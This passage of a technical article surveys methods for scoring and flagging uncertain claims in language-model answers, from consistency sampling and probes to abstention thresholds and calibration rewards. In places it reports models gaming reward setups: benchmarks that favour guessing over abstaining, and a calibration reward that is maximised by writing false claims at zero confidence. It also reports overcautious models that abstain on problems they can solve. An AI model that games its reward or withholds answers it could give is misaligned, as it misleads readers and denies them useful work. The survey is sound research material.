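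Agreement can mislead when one error produces others. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. The later sentences fit the earlier ones, and other samples may contain much the same story. Fan and colleagues' method turns each claim into up to three short questions and asks the model to answer them in a new session, without the biography. If the replies contradict the biography 60% of the time for one question and 20% for another, the claim's "faithfulness" is 1 − (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. The method then carries some of that doubt over to later claims, with less weight the further away they are. Fan and colleagues report better results than with earlier methods.

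Bouchard and colleagues also tried separate questions and got poor results, with AUROC between 0.56 and 0.65. They attribute this to claims that are hard to turn into good questions. For example, a system checking "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might ask for her profession, and the model could correctly answer "comedian" once and "presenter" the next time. The two studies score the replies differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Bouchard and colleagues measured whether the replies agreed with each other, which "comedian" and "presenter" do not. Fan and colleagues looked for replies that contradicted the original text, and neither of these contradicts "actor".

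A probe estimates the score from the model's activations while the model writes. It needs labelled examples for training and access to the model's internals, so a company can build one for its own model but its customers cannot.

The table compares how much computation each method needs for an answer with 25 claims. The figures for agreement and separate questions come from the formulas in Bouchard and colleagues, with five samples in each case, and the figure for the probe comes from Zhang and colleagues.

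| Source of the score | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1 to 25 short queries |
| Agreement with five more answers | Text only | 6 generations and 125 comparisons |
| Separate question for each claim | Text only | 176 generations, mostly short |
| Probe | Activations | Under 3% more time, after training |

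Scores from different sources can also be combined. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, take a weighted average of sample agreement and a separate rating of the claim. With a weight of 0.3 on agreement, a claim that appears in half the samples and has a rating of 0.9 gets 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78. They choose the weight for each model using a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o on trivia, agreement alone gave the best result, with an expected calibration error of 0.006. A rescaled score for the whole answer had a much higher calibration error (0.096) but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.62.

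### How SPANUQ learns from twenty samples

SPANUQ, the probe by Zhang and colleagues, is an attempt to get the benefit of repeated sampling without having to sample repeatedly for each new answer. The sampling happens once, to create training labels, and the probe learns to predict those labels from a single answer.

Zhang and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts, including search queries, trivia, requests for biographies and questions about common misconceptions. For each prompt, Qwen3-14B wrote a main answer by always choosing the most probable token, and then 20 more by random sampling. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into claims and compared every claim with each of the 20 samples, deciding whether the sample supported it, contradicted it or did not mention it. The label is the contradiction rate:

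*u* = contradicting samples ÷ (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

With invented counts for the Curie biography, the calculation looks like this:

| Claim | Support | Contradict | No mention | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 ÷ 19 = 0 |
| Prize year was 1901 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 |
| Married in 1895 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |

The calculation leaves out samples that do not mention a claim, because a short biography may skip the wedding. If those samples counted against the claim, the wedding year would get 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95 just for being a minor detail. Leaving them out, however, means that its label depends on only two samples. Zhang and colleagues say that one misjudged sample can move a label by at most 0.05, but this holds only if all 20 samples take a position. In the last row, one wrong verdict would change the label from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

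After dropping claims that no sample addressed, Zhang and colleagues had about 293,000 labelled spans. About 62% had a contradiction rate below 0.1, 18% had a rate above 0.9, and the rest were in between. For each model, the sampling took about 40 hours of GPU time and the calls to Claude cost about $1,000. Training the probe took three to nine hours on one GPU.

The probe averages the activations from three layers (22, 24 and 26 of the 40 in Qwen3-14B), where the signal was strongest in preliminary tests. It has 32 slots, each of which outputs a start, an end, a probability that the span is a real claim and an uncertainty score. During training, an algorithm pairs every labelled span with the slot that fits it best, and the unpaired slots are trained to indicate that they contain no claim. A typical answer has about 15 spans, so roughly half the slots stay empty. The software discards any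 span whose probability of being a real claim is below 0.5. Two slots can cover the same words, which allows the probe to mark overlapping claims.

Since most labels are close to 0 or 1, each slot outputs a mixture of three curves over that range, each with a weight and a mean. The slot's uncertainty score is the weighted average of the means. For example, if the weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and the means are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, the score is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.665, or about 0.73. Using three curves instead of one reduced the expected calibration error from 0.052 to 0.020. The probe then makes a second pass with its first estimates as extra input, and the second pass gets 70% of the weight in the final score.

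The detector found 97% of the labelled spans, and 86% of its proposals matched one. But the matching rule was lenient. A proposal counted if the words it shared with the labelled span made up at least 30% of all the words in either. For example, "Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901" would match a label covering only "in 1901", because they share two words out of six, or 33%. A reader who saw the longer span marked would not know whether to check the prize, the subject or the year.

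### What the AUROC of 0.939 measures

To test the scores, Zhang and colleagues first measured how well each method separated spans with a contradiction rate of at least 0.5 from the others. Five annotators then judged 2,000 spans, citing an outside reference for each, and found 18.6% incorrect. The last column shows the error rate among the spans that remain after removing the fifth that each method rated most doubtful.

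| Method | AUROC against contradiction labels | Wrong after removing a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| SPANUQ | 0.939 | 10.5% |
| Simpler probe, given the correct spans | 0.881 | 12.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, agreement with ten samples | 0.808 | 16.1% |
| Token uncertainty | 0.603 | 15.2% |
| Stated confidence | 0.593 | 16.4% |

The comparison of SPANUQ with SelfCheckGPT and stated confidence is not quite fair. Zhang and colleagues used the latter two methods to produce one score per answer and gave that score to every span in it, so "Warsaw" and "1901" would get the same value. Part of SPANUQ's lead therefore comes from scoring smaller units. Unlike the other two methods, SPANUQ also trained on the same kind of labels that the AUROC test uses.

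The human judgements are better evidence because they were not used in training. Of the 2,000 spans, about 372 were wrong. The 400 spans that were removed contained about 204 of these errors, and the 1,600 that remained contained about 168. If a product had marked those 400 spans instead of removing them, about half the marks would have been on false claims, and 45% of the false claims would have gone unmarked. Each span had only one judge, so the study does not show how often people would disagree about what is wrong.

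### Whether a claim is true and whether the model repeats it

The contradiction rate measures whether a model is consistent. No search result or reference work enters the calculation. A reader wants to know whether the claim is true, and the human judgements show how far the two differ:

| Contradiction rate | Spans | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
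| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% |

Spans with a higher rate were wrong more often, but 22.3% of the 291 spans with a rate of 0.5 or more were correct. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of the correct ones and found that in 40 the samples really conflicted and the main answer happened to contain the right version. The other five came from problems such as badly split claims or differences in wording. So marking most of these spans would be accurate only if a mark means "the model is unsure" rather than "this is probably false".

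Errors at the other end are more serious for a reader. Among the 1,709 spans with a rate below 0.5, 8.6% were wrong. These roughly 147 claims account for two in five of all the errors. Zhang and colleagues describe them as mistakes that the model made in every sample. The table suggests that this is true of only some of them, since about 90 had a rate below 0.2 and the rest had at least some samples against them. A lower threshold would catch many of the rest, but it would also mark more true claims.

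The alternative is to train a probe on whether claims are true. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each name, date or citation in a model's answers and label each one as supported or not. They then trained a probe to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an unsupported item. An item's score is the highest among its tokens, because only part of an item may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, a very simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also adjusted the model's layers reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.71.

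The better probe caught 72% of the unsupported items at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. In an answer with 90 true items and 10 false ones, it would mark about 7 false items and 9 true ones, so fewer than half the marks would be on errors.

The truth labels contain mistakes too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. These mistakes limit how well a probe can learn and how precisely its performance can be measured.

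Such a probe may also depend less on the model's own doubt than its inputs suggest. Obeso and colleagues ran probes trained on one model over text written by other models, and AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The probes must have learned something about which statements tend to be false, whichever model wrote them. That is useful to a reader, but a developer who wants marks to reflect what the model would say if asked again would do better to train the probe on consistency.

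### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the wrong answer 1901 in all 20 samples, the contradiction rate is 0, the same as for its most reliable facts. Using 200 samples would not help. Such errors can push a consistency score's AUROC below 0.5, the level expected by chance. Suppose every false claim in a test is a repeated error with full agreement, while 70% of true claims have full agreement and the rest have slightly less. A false claim then ties with a true one 70% of the time and looks safer 30% of the time. Since ties count half, AUROC is 0.35.

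Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied between samples and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. A probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so the activations still contained some sign of the error, but a weaker one.

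Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more that repeated. If that continued in later models, checking for agreement between samples would miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The models date from 2024. The researchers also used a sampling setting that produces less variety than the one in SPANUQ, so some of the repeated errors might have varied under a different setting.

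A second model can help because models often differ in the mistakes they repeat. Llama-3.1-70B made the same repeated error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes raised AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B.

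Common misconceptions are a harder case, because many models have learned them from similar text. Abbasli and colleagues tested their combined score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around these misconceptions. For GPT-4o, the calibration error rose from 0.006 on trivia to 0.412 on TruthfulQA. A method in which one model cross-examines another's answer had an error of only 0.112 for GPT-4o, but 0.997 for the small model Mistral-7B. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that these questions need an active check, such as cross-examination or a search for evidence.

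Searching for every claim is slow and expensive, so Zhang and colleagues suggest searching only for the spans with high uncertainty. This would save most of the time and money, but it would miss repeated errors because they have low uncertainty scores.

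## Deciding between a plain claim, a marked claim, a vaguer claim and a gap

A score for each span doesn't determine how to present it. If the year given for Curie's prize has a 70% chance of being right, the software could print it plainly, mark it, replace it with "the early 1900s" or leave a gap. The best choice depends on how much a correct claim would help the reader and how much a wrong one would harm them. Most tests of language models don't account for the harm.

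### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with no idea of someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it, so guessing has a higher expected score than leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its guidelines "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to select the ones that guess.

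The effect is large. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 short factual questions to two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 0.160 | 0.206 |
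| Score if each error costs one point | −0.048 | −0.562 |

On the usual measure, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong more than three times as often. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it was more cautious, not because it had learned fewer facts.

### The threshold rule

The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score is:

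*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. C. K. Chow published a version of this idea for recognition systems in 1970. Kalai and colleagues add that tests should state the threshold in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty for errors is low and hold back when it is high.

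Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number does not change the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for an error and 0 for abstaining, which makes the expected score *q* − *t*. The paper also warns that the rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it estimates *q* well. Suppose the threshold is 75%, with 1 point for a correct answer and −3 for an error. If a model is 90% confident in its answers, its expected score is 0.6 points per question. If only 60% of those answers are right, it loses an average of 0.6 points per question.

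### Marking as a third choice

The rule so far has two actions. To add marking, we also need scores for marked claims. All the scores here are assumptions chosen for illustration. A plain claim scores 1 if correct and −4 if wrong. A marked claim scores only 0.6 if correct, because the reader has to take time to check it, and only −0.5 if wrong, because the reader was warned. A gap scores 0.

| Action | Expected score | At 30% | At 70% | At 95% |
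|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | *q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 4 | −2.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| Marked claim | 0.6*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) = 1.1*q* − 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prize year is 70% likely to be right, it is worth printing with a mark. Printing it plainly would lose half a point on average, and leaving it out would deprive the reader of a year that is probably right.

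Marking a claim is better than leaving a gap when 1.1*q* is more than 0.5, or *q* is above about 45%. A plain claim is better than a marked one when 5*q* − 4 is more than 1.1*q* − 0.5, or *q* is above about 90%. Without marks, the software would leave a gap when *q* is below 80% and make a plain claim above that. Marks therefore let it include claims between 45% and 80% that it would otherwise omit, and add a warning to claims between 80% and 90%.

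The bands move when errors cost more:

| Cost of a wrong plain claim | Cost of a wrong marked claim | Gap below | Plain claim above | Best choice at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 45% | 90% | Mark |
| 8 | 1 | 63% | 95% | Mark |
| 20 | 2.5 | 81% | 98% | Gap |
| 4 | 2 | 77% | 83% | Gap |

In the second and third rows, every error is more harmful, so both boundaries rise. The last row keeps the original penalty for wrong plain claims but assumes that readers often trust marked claims without checking them. Marking is then the best choice only between 77% and 83%. If the penalty for a wrong marked claim is 2.4 or more, marking is never the best choice.

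The human judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected give an idea of how often the software would take each action. With the original values, and based on the share of correct claims in each group, it would print a claim plainly if its contradiction rate was below 0.2, mark it if the rate was between 0.2 and 0.6, and leave a gap if the rate was higher. Of the 2,000 claims, it would print 1,562 plainly, mark 188 and leave gaps for 250.

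Printing all 2,000 claims plainly would score 0.07 per claim, and using the three bands would score 0.57. Turning the 188 marked claims into gaps would lower that only to 0.55. With these values, most of the gain comes from removing claims that are probably false, and marks add little. Marks would add more if more claims fell in the middle band. That would probably happen in a product whose scoring method needs less computation, because contradiction rates from 20 repeated answers are among the better scores available.

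### When a vaguer claim is better

A vaguer claim such as "in the early 1900s" is the main alternative to a marked one such as "1903?". Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to choose the level of detail. They took 1,640 prominent people from a Wikipedia list and asked each model 20 times per question when and where they were born and died. The training target was the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. For example, if the answers gave different days but at least 16 agreed on 1879, the target was "1879". If no value had that much support, the target was "I don't know". The targets depended only on agreement, not on whether the shared value was true. For other kinds of question, the researchers tested whether the model ranked the correct answer above 20 distractors at each level of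 detail.

They scored an error as -1, no answer as 0 and a correct answer as up to 1, depending on how far it narrowed down a period of 1,000 years. An exact day narrows it by a factor of 365,000 and scores 1. A year narrows it by a factor of 1,000 and scores log 1,000 ÷ log 365,000, or 0.54. By the same formula, a decade scores 0.36 and a century 0.18.

| Model | Correct dates, before → after | Score, before → after | Best fixed level |
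|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% → 56% | −0.74 → 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 70% | −0.24 → 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% → 70% | 0.20 → 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | −0.03 → 0.16 | 0.30 |

The last column shows what the untrained model would have scored if software had cut its dates to a single level. That level was the century for the smallest model and the year for the others. This score is hard to beat because the researchers chose the level that did best on the test itself. Two models clearly beat it, one tied, and Gemma, the largest, did worse.

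Gemma was the exception elsewhere too. On places, the score rose for the other three models but fell from 0.19 to 0.17 for Gemma. On types of question that were not in the training data, all four gave more correct answers, with gains of 11 to 33 percentage points. However, the original Gemma did better than the trained version in a comparison that ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. In most of the cases where the original did better, the trained version had answered wrongly and the original had not answered. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the fixed requirement of 16 out of 20 encouraged answers despite disagreement, but they did not try other values.

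One argument for vagueness over hedging is that "probably March 10, 1879" does not show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. This is a fair objection to a hedging phrase, but a mark on "10" alone would show that only the day is in doubt. The choice between a vaguer claim and a marked one depends more on what the reader needs.

Suppose the model is 98% sure that Curie won the prize in the early 1900s and 70% sure of the year. If a correct "early 1900s" earns *v* points and a wrong one loses 4 points, its expected score is 0.98*v* − 0.08. This is higher than the marked year's 0.27 when *v* is more than about 0.36. A reader who wants a general idea of Curie's career gets most of the value from the decade, so the vaguer claim is better for them. On Ellinger and Groh's scale, a decade is worth two-thirds as much as a year. A student filling in a timeline gets almost nothing from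 the decade and would rather have the marked year, which they can look up.

The vaguer claim is also better when no single candidate is likely. If a model's repeated answers are spread over four years in one decade, each year may have only a 20% or 30% chance of being right, which is too low to print even with a mark. A vaguer claim also suits a reader who cannot check the answer, such as someone listening to a voice assistant while driving.

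Dates and places are well suited to vaguer claims because every day belongs to a year and every city to a country. Some claims have no useful broader version. If a model is unsure whether a function returns a list or a single number, writing that it returns a value doesn't help the reader. When a broader version exists, an answer can include both, as in "in the early 1900s, possibly 1903". This takes a few more words, but it gives the reader a period to rely on and a specific year to check.

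### When to leave a claim out

The calculation above treats claims as independent, but often many claims depend on one. Suppose a user asks about a little-known chemist, and the model is 60% sure which of two people with that name the user means. If each of ten claims would be 95% reliable for the right person, each has a 57% chance of being right, which is in the band for marking. But the claims would mostly be wrong together, because four times in ten the whole biography describes someone else. Marking all ten wouldn't show that the doubts share a cause, and marking only the name would make the ten claims seem reliable. It is better to ask which chemist the user means, or to abstain.

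The same applies to a calculation whose first step is doubtful. The answer can sometimes state the condition, as in "if the loan is interest-free, the payments are as follows", and then continue without marks. This works only if the reader can tell whether the condition holds.

A guess may also do harm even when it is marked. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift. Someone in a hurry may use the figure for the lift despite the question mark. If a wrong marked figure loses 20 points and a correct one gains 0.6, marking beats a gap only when the figure is more than 97% likely to be correct, since 20/(20 + 0.6) is 0.97. A drug dose or an accusation against a named person calls for similar caution. So does output that goes to another program, which may strip out the mark and keep the number.

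As in an edited text, a gap is more useful if it describes what is missing. A reader who sees "I don't have a reliable figure for the load limit, which should be on the plate inside the lift" knows where to look. A gap can also trigger a web search before the answer reaches the reader.

### Why stating the threshold is not enough

The easiest way to apply the threshold rule is to put it in the prompt, but models follow it poorly. Kalai and colleagues (2026) told four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how they would be scored. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that 11 models responded even less to stated penalties on mathematics, medicine and science questions. With penalties of up to 100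 points per error, these models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

A model can abstain more often without following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The threshold still had almost no effect when Moon told the models the probability that a given answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. Wording also affected a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The model hardly abstained with the prompt used for other models,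 so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

### Training models to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, applies the penalty during training instead. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses a fixed amount λ, so the confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

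A larger model's error rate on competition mathematics fell from 11.4% to 2.75% as the penalty for an error rose from 0 to 10. Its rate of correct answers also fell, from about 89% to 63%, so it lost roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided. That is a good trade if an error really deserves a ten-point penalty, but a poor one for a reader who would have checked an answer marked as uncertain.

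Penalising errors can also lead a model to answer almost everything or almost nothing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports on a small model that solved 70% of a set of school mathematics problems, which makes the break-even penalty 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. At a quarter of that penalty, the model almost never abstained. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training, so it had not learned to separate the problems it could solve from those it couldn't. A developer who penalises unmarked errors too heavily could similarly end up with a model that marks every claim.

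A fixed penalty also gives a model only one threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model that would adjust to a penalty in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 across separately trained models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to a step in the training method. The method samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, a measure of their spread.

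For example, a group of eight answers might contain six right ones, which score 1 each, and two wrong ones. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer scores −1, the average is 0.5 and each wrong answer is 1.5 below average. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer scores −9, the average is −1.5 and each wrong answer is 7.5 below average. But the spread is also five times as large, so dividing by the spread gives −1.73 for a wrong answer in both cases, and the model can't learn from the higher penalty.

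He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training, because penalties that approach infinity near 100% made training unstable. Their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the target in the prompt was 10%, and on about 49% when it was 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

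The average is a poor guide for biographies. The model met every target on school mathematics, but on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy was on average 38 points below the target. A 30-billion-parameter version was 37 points below. Dates and names in a biography are much more like the SimpleQA questions than like school mathematics.

A developer can instead keep the threshold outside the model and have software compare it with a calibrated score. Raising the threshold then never produces more answers, and the same software could apply two thresholds, one for gaps and one for marks. Moon tried a single threshold. At 50%, it did better than the "I abstain" instruction when the score was calibrated on the same questions used for the test. When the score was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, it did worse than the instruction at 75%.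 Calibration therefore requires checked examples of the kind of question the system will be used for.

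## Training with a truth label for each claim

Separate software can add marks to an answer, using a score for each span. A developer can also train the model to write the marks itself, which takes no extra samples after training. Models need this training because they don't learn to write the marks from their pretraining text.

### Doubt as a figure of speech

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, studied models trained only to predict text. They trained one of them, with 318 million parameters, entirely on Classical Chinese. They gave it 92 openings about real historical events and 92 about invented ones, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Average perplexity was 31 for real events and 75 for invented ones, so the model's probabilities held some information about which events had happened.

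Its wording did not reflect that information. Phrases such as "not known" or "I have not heard" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues trace this to the training text, where officials often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident reply, so the model had learned such phrases as a polite way to start an answer. They call the gap only suggestive, because the figures come from seven snapshots of a single training run.

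They also tested four English and three Japanese models. The English models used expressions of doubt in roughly 3% to 6% of answers to both kinds of question. The Japanese models, which were trained partly on Wikipedia, almost never used them. None of the eight models used them significantly more often when answering unfamiliar questions. The largest English model completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

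All eight models are very small by current standards, and counting set phrases misses other ways of expressing doubt, so a much larger model might do better. But *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that models state their confidence poorly without explicit training, and describes reinforcement learning that targets confidence as the leading remedy.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards candour

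Such training needs a reward that the model cannot increase by exaggerating, and the squared gap from the Brier score can supply one. Suppose a claim earns 1 point if it is true and 0 if it is false, minus that gap. With a stated confidence of *p*, a true claim then earns 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*², and a false one loses *p*². If the claim's real chance of being true is *q*, the expected reward is:

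*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²

The slope of this curve is 2*q* − 2*p*. It is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the reward peaks at *p* = *q*.

The logarithmic rule pays ln *p* for a true claim and ln(1 − *p*) for a false one. Its expected value, *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), also peaks at *p* = *q*. A linear reward, 1 minus the plain gap, does not. The table shows what a model can expect to earn if the year it gives for Curie's prize has a 60% chance of being right:

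| Stated confidence | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | −0.98 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | minus infinity | 0.60 |

If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, the quadratic rule gives the model an average reward of 0.36 for stating a confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 for stating 1.0. The linear reward keeps rising until the stated confidence reaches 1.0, so it would teach the model to present every likely claim as certain.

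The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most at the extremes. A false claim can lose at most 1 point under the quadratic rule, but under the logarithmic rule it loses 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, with no upper limit. The logarithmic rule therefore suits a product in which confident errors do the most harm, but one mistaken truth label on a confident claim can outweigh many correct labels. Under both rules, the expected score changes little near the correct probability. Stating 0.5 when the correct probability is 0.6 lowers it by only 0.01 or 0.02 points, so gross overconfidence is much easier to train away than small errors.

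### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025; not the group behind SPANUQ) applied the logarithmic rule to long answers. They trained two open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to write a whole number from 0 to 10 after every sentence, where 10 means the sentence is very likely to be correct.

For each training question, the model writes a paragraph about one of roughly 6,300 people, places and things that have come up in conversations with chatbots. A second model compares each sentence with the top ten Google results for the subject and rates it from 0 to 10. The researchers tried two ways of training on these ratings.

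In the first, the model writes several answers to each question, scoring the sentences in them, and receives a reward for each answer. If *c* is the model's score for a sentence and *f* is the fact-checker's rating, both divided by 10, the reward for that sentence is *f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*). For a sentence with a rating of 2, a score of 9 gives −1.86 and a score of 2 gives −0.50. The published code also increases the differences between good and bad rewards, adds a small bonus for correct sentences and penalises malformed scores.

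The other method uses preference pairs, two copies of an answer with the same sentences but different scores. The preferred copy has the fact-checker's ratings, and the rejected copy has a different random number after each sentence. With invented ratings, a pair for part of the Curie biography might look like this:

| Sentence | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a physicist, born in Warsaw in 1867. | 10 | 3 |
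| Together they discovered radium. | 10 | 9 |
| She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901 and died in 1934. | 6 | 8 |

Training makes the preferred copy more probable relative to the rejected one. Since the copies have identical words and differ only in their scores, the model learns only about scores. But the method treats a small error, such as 9 instead of 10, the same as a large one.

The ratings are reasonably reliable. Two people rated 312 of the sentences, and their average ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with that of the fact-checker, GPT-4o. The correlation between the two people was 0.91. However, a rating measures how much of a sentence is right. The fact-checker's instructions give a 6 to a sentence that has the year of Einstein's Nobel Prize right but wrongly says it was for relativity. A 6 from the trained model can therefore mean that one detail is probably wrong or that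 the whole sentence is in doubt.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models in two settings. In free-form tagging, each model writes its own answer and scores it, as it would in a product. Models are hard to compare in this setting because one that writes safer sentences has an easier task. In iterative tagging, every model gets the same finished text and adds scores one sentence at a time. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on biographies of 183 people. LUQ is an earlier method that compares repeated answers. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate answers that already have the right scores.

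| Method | Calibration error, fixed text | Rank correlation, fixed text | Calibration error, own text | Rank correlation, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.295 | 0.638 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| Supervised training | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.261 | 0.589 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.042 | 0.647 | 0.111 | 0.687 |
| Preference pairs | 0.073 | 0.656 | 0.061 | 0.674 |

Both forms of LoVeC are far better calibrated than LUQ, but on fixed text they are only slightly better at ranking sentences, which determines which ones get marked. Adjusting LUQ's scores on a set of checked answers might also remove part of LoVeC's lead in calibration. LoVeC's clearest advantage is speed, since it took about a twentieth of LUQ's time on 792 questions. The two methods also seem to catch different errors. Averaging LUQ's scores with those of the model trained on preference pairs raised the rank correlation on that model's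 own biographies from 0.674 to 0.725, although the calibration error rose to 0.180.

Supervised training did worse partly because it treats the scores as unrelated words. In one example, the most probable scores, in order, were 10, 0, 1 and 4 after supervised training, and 10, 9, 8 and 7 after training with the logarithmic reward. The choice of reward also affected calibration. On held-out questions of the kind used in training, the calibration error was 0.025 with the logarithmic reward, 0.087 with a quadratic one and 0.108 with a linear one.

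LoVeC left the accuracy of the sentences almost unchanged, so readers would see about as many errors as before, but with better warnings. Some errors still get high scores. In one published example, about a US Supreme Court ruling on expert evidence, the model gives an 8 to the false statement that the ruling gave a panel of scientific advisers the job of evaluating such evidence. Three sentences later, it correctly assigns the job to the trial judge and gives that statement a 10.

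### How a reward for honesty can backfire

A scoring rule rewards honest confidence in a claim, but the model also chooses which claims to make. The safest way to be perfectly calibrated is to write something false and give it a confidence of 0. If the reward is minus the squared gap between the confidence and the truth label (1 for true, 0 for false), this scores 0, the highest possible score. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being true, given a confidence of 0.6, scores −0.24 on average.

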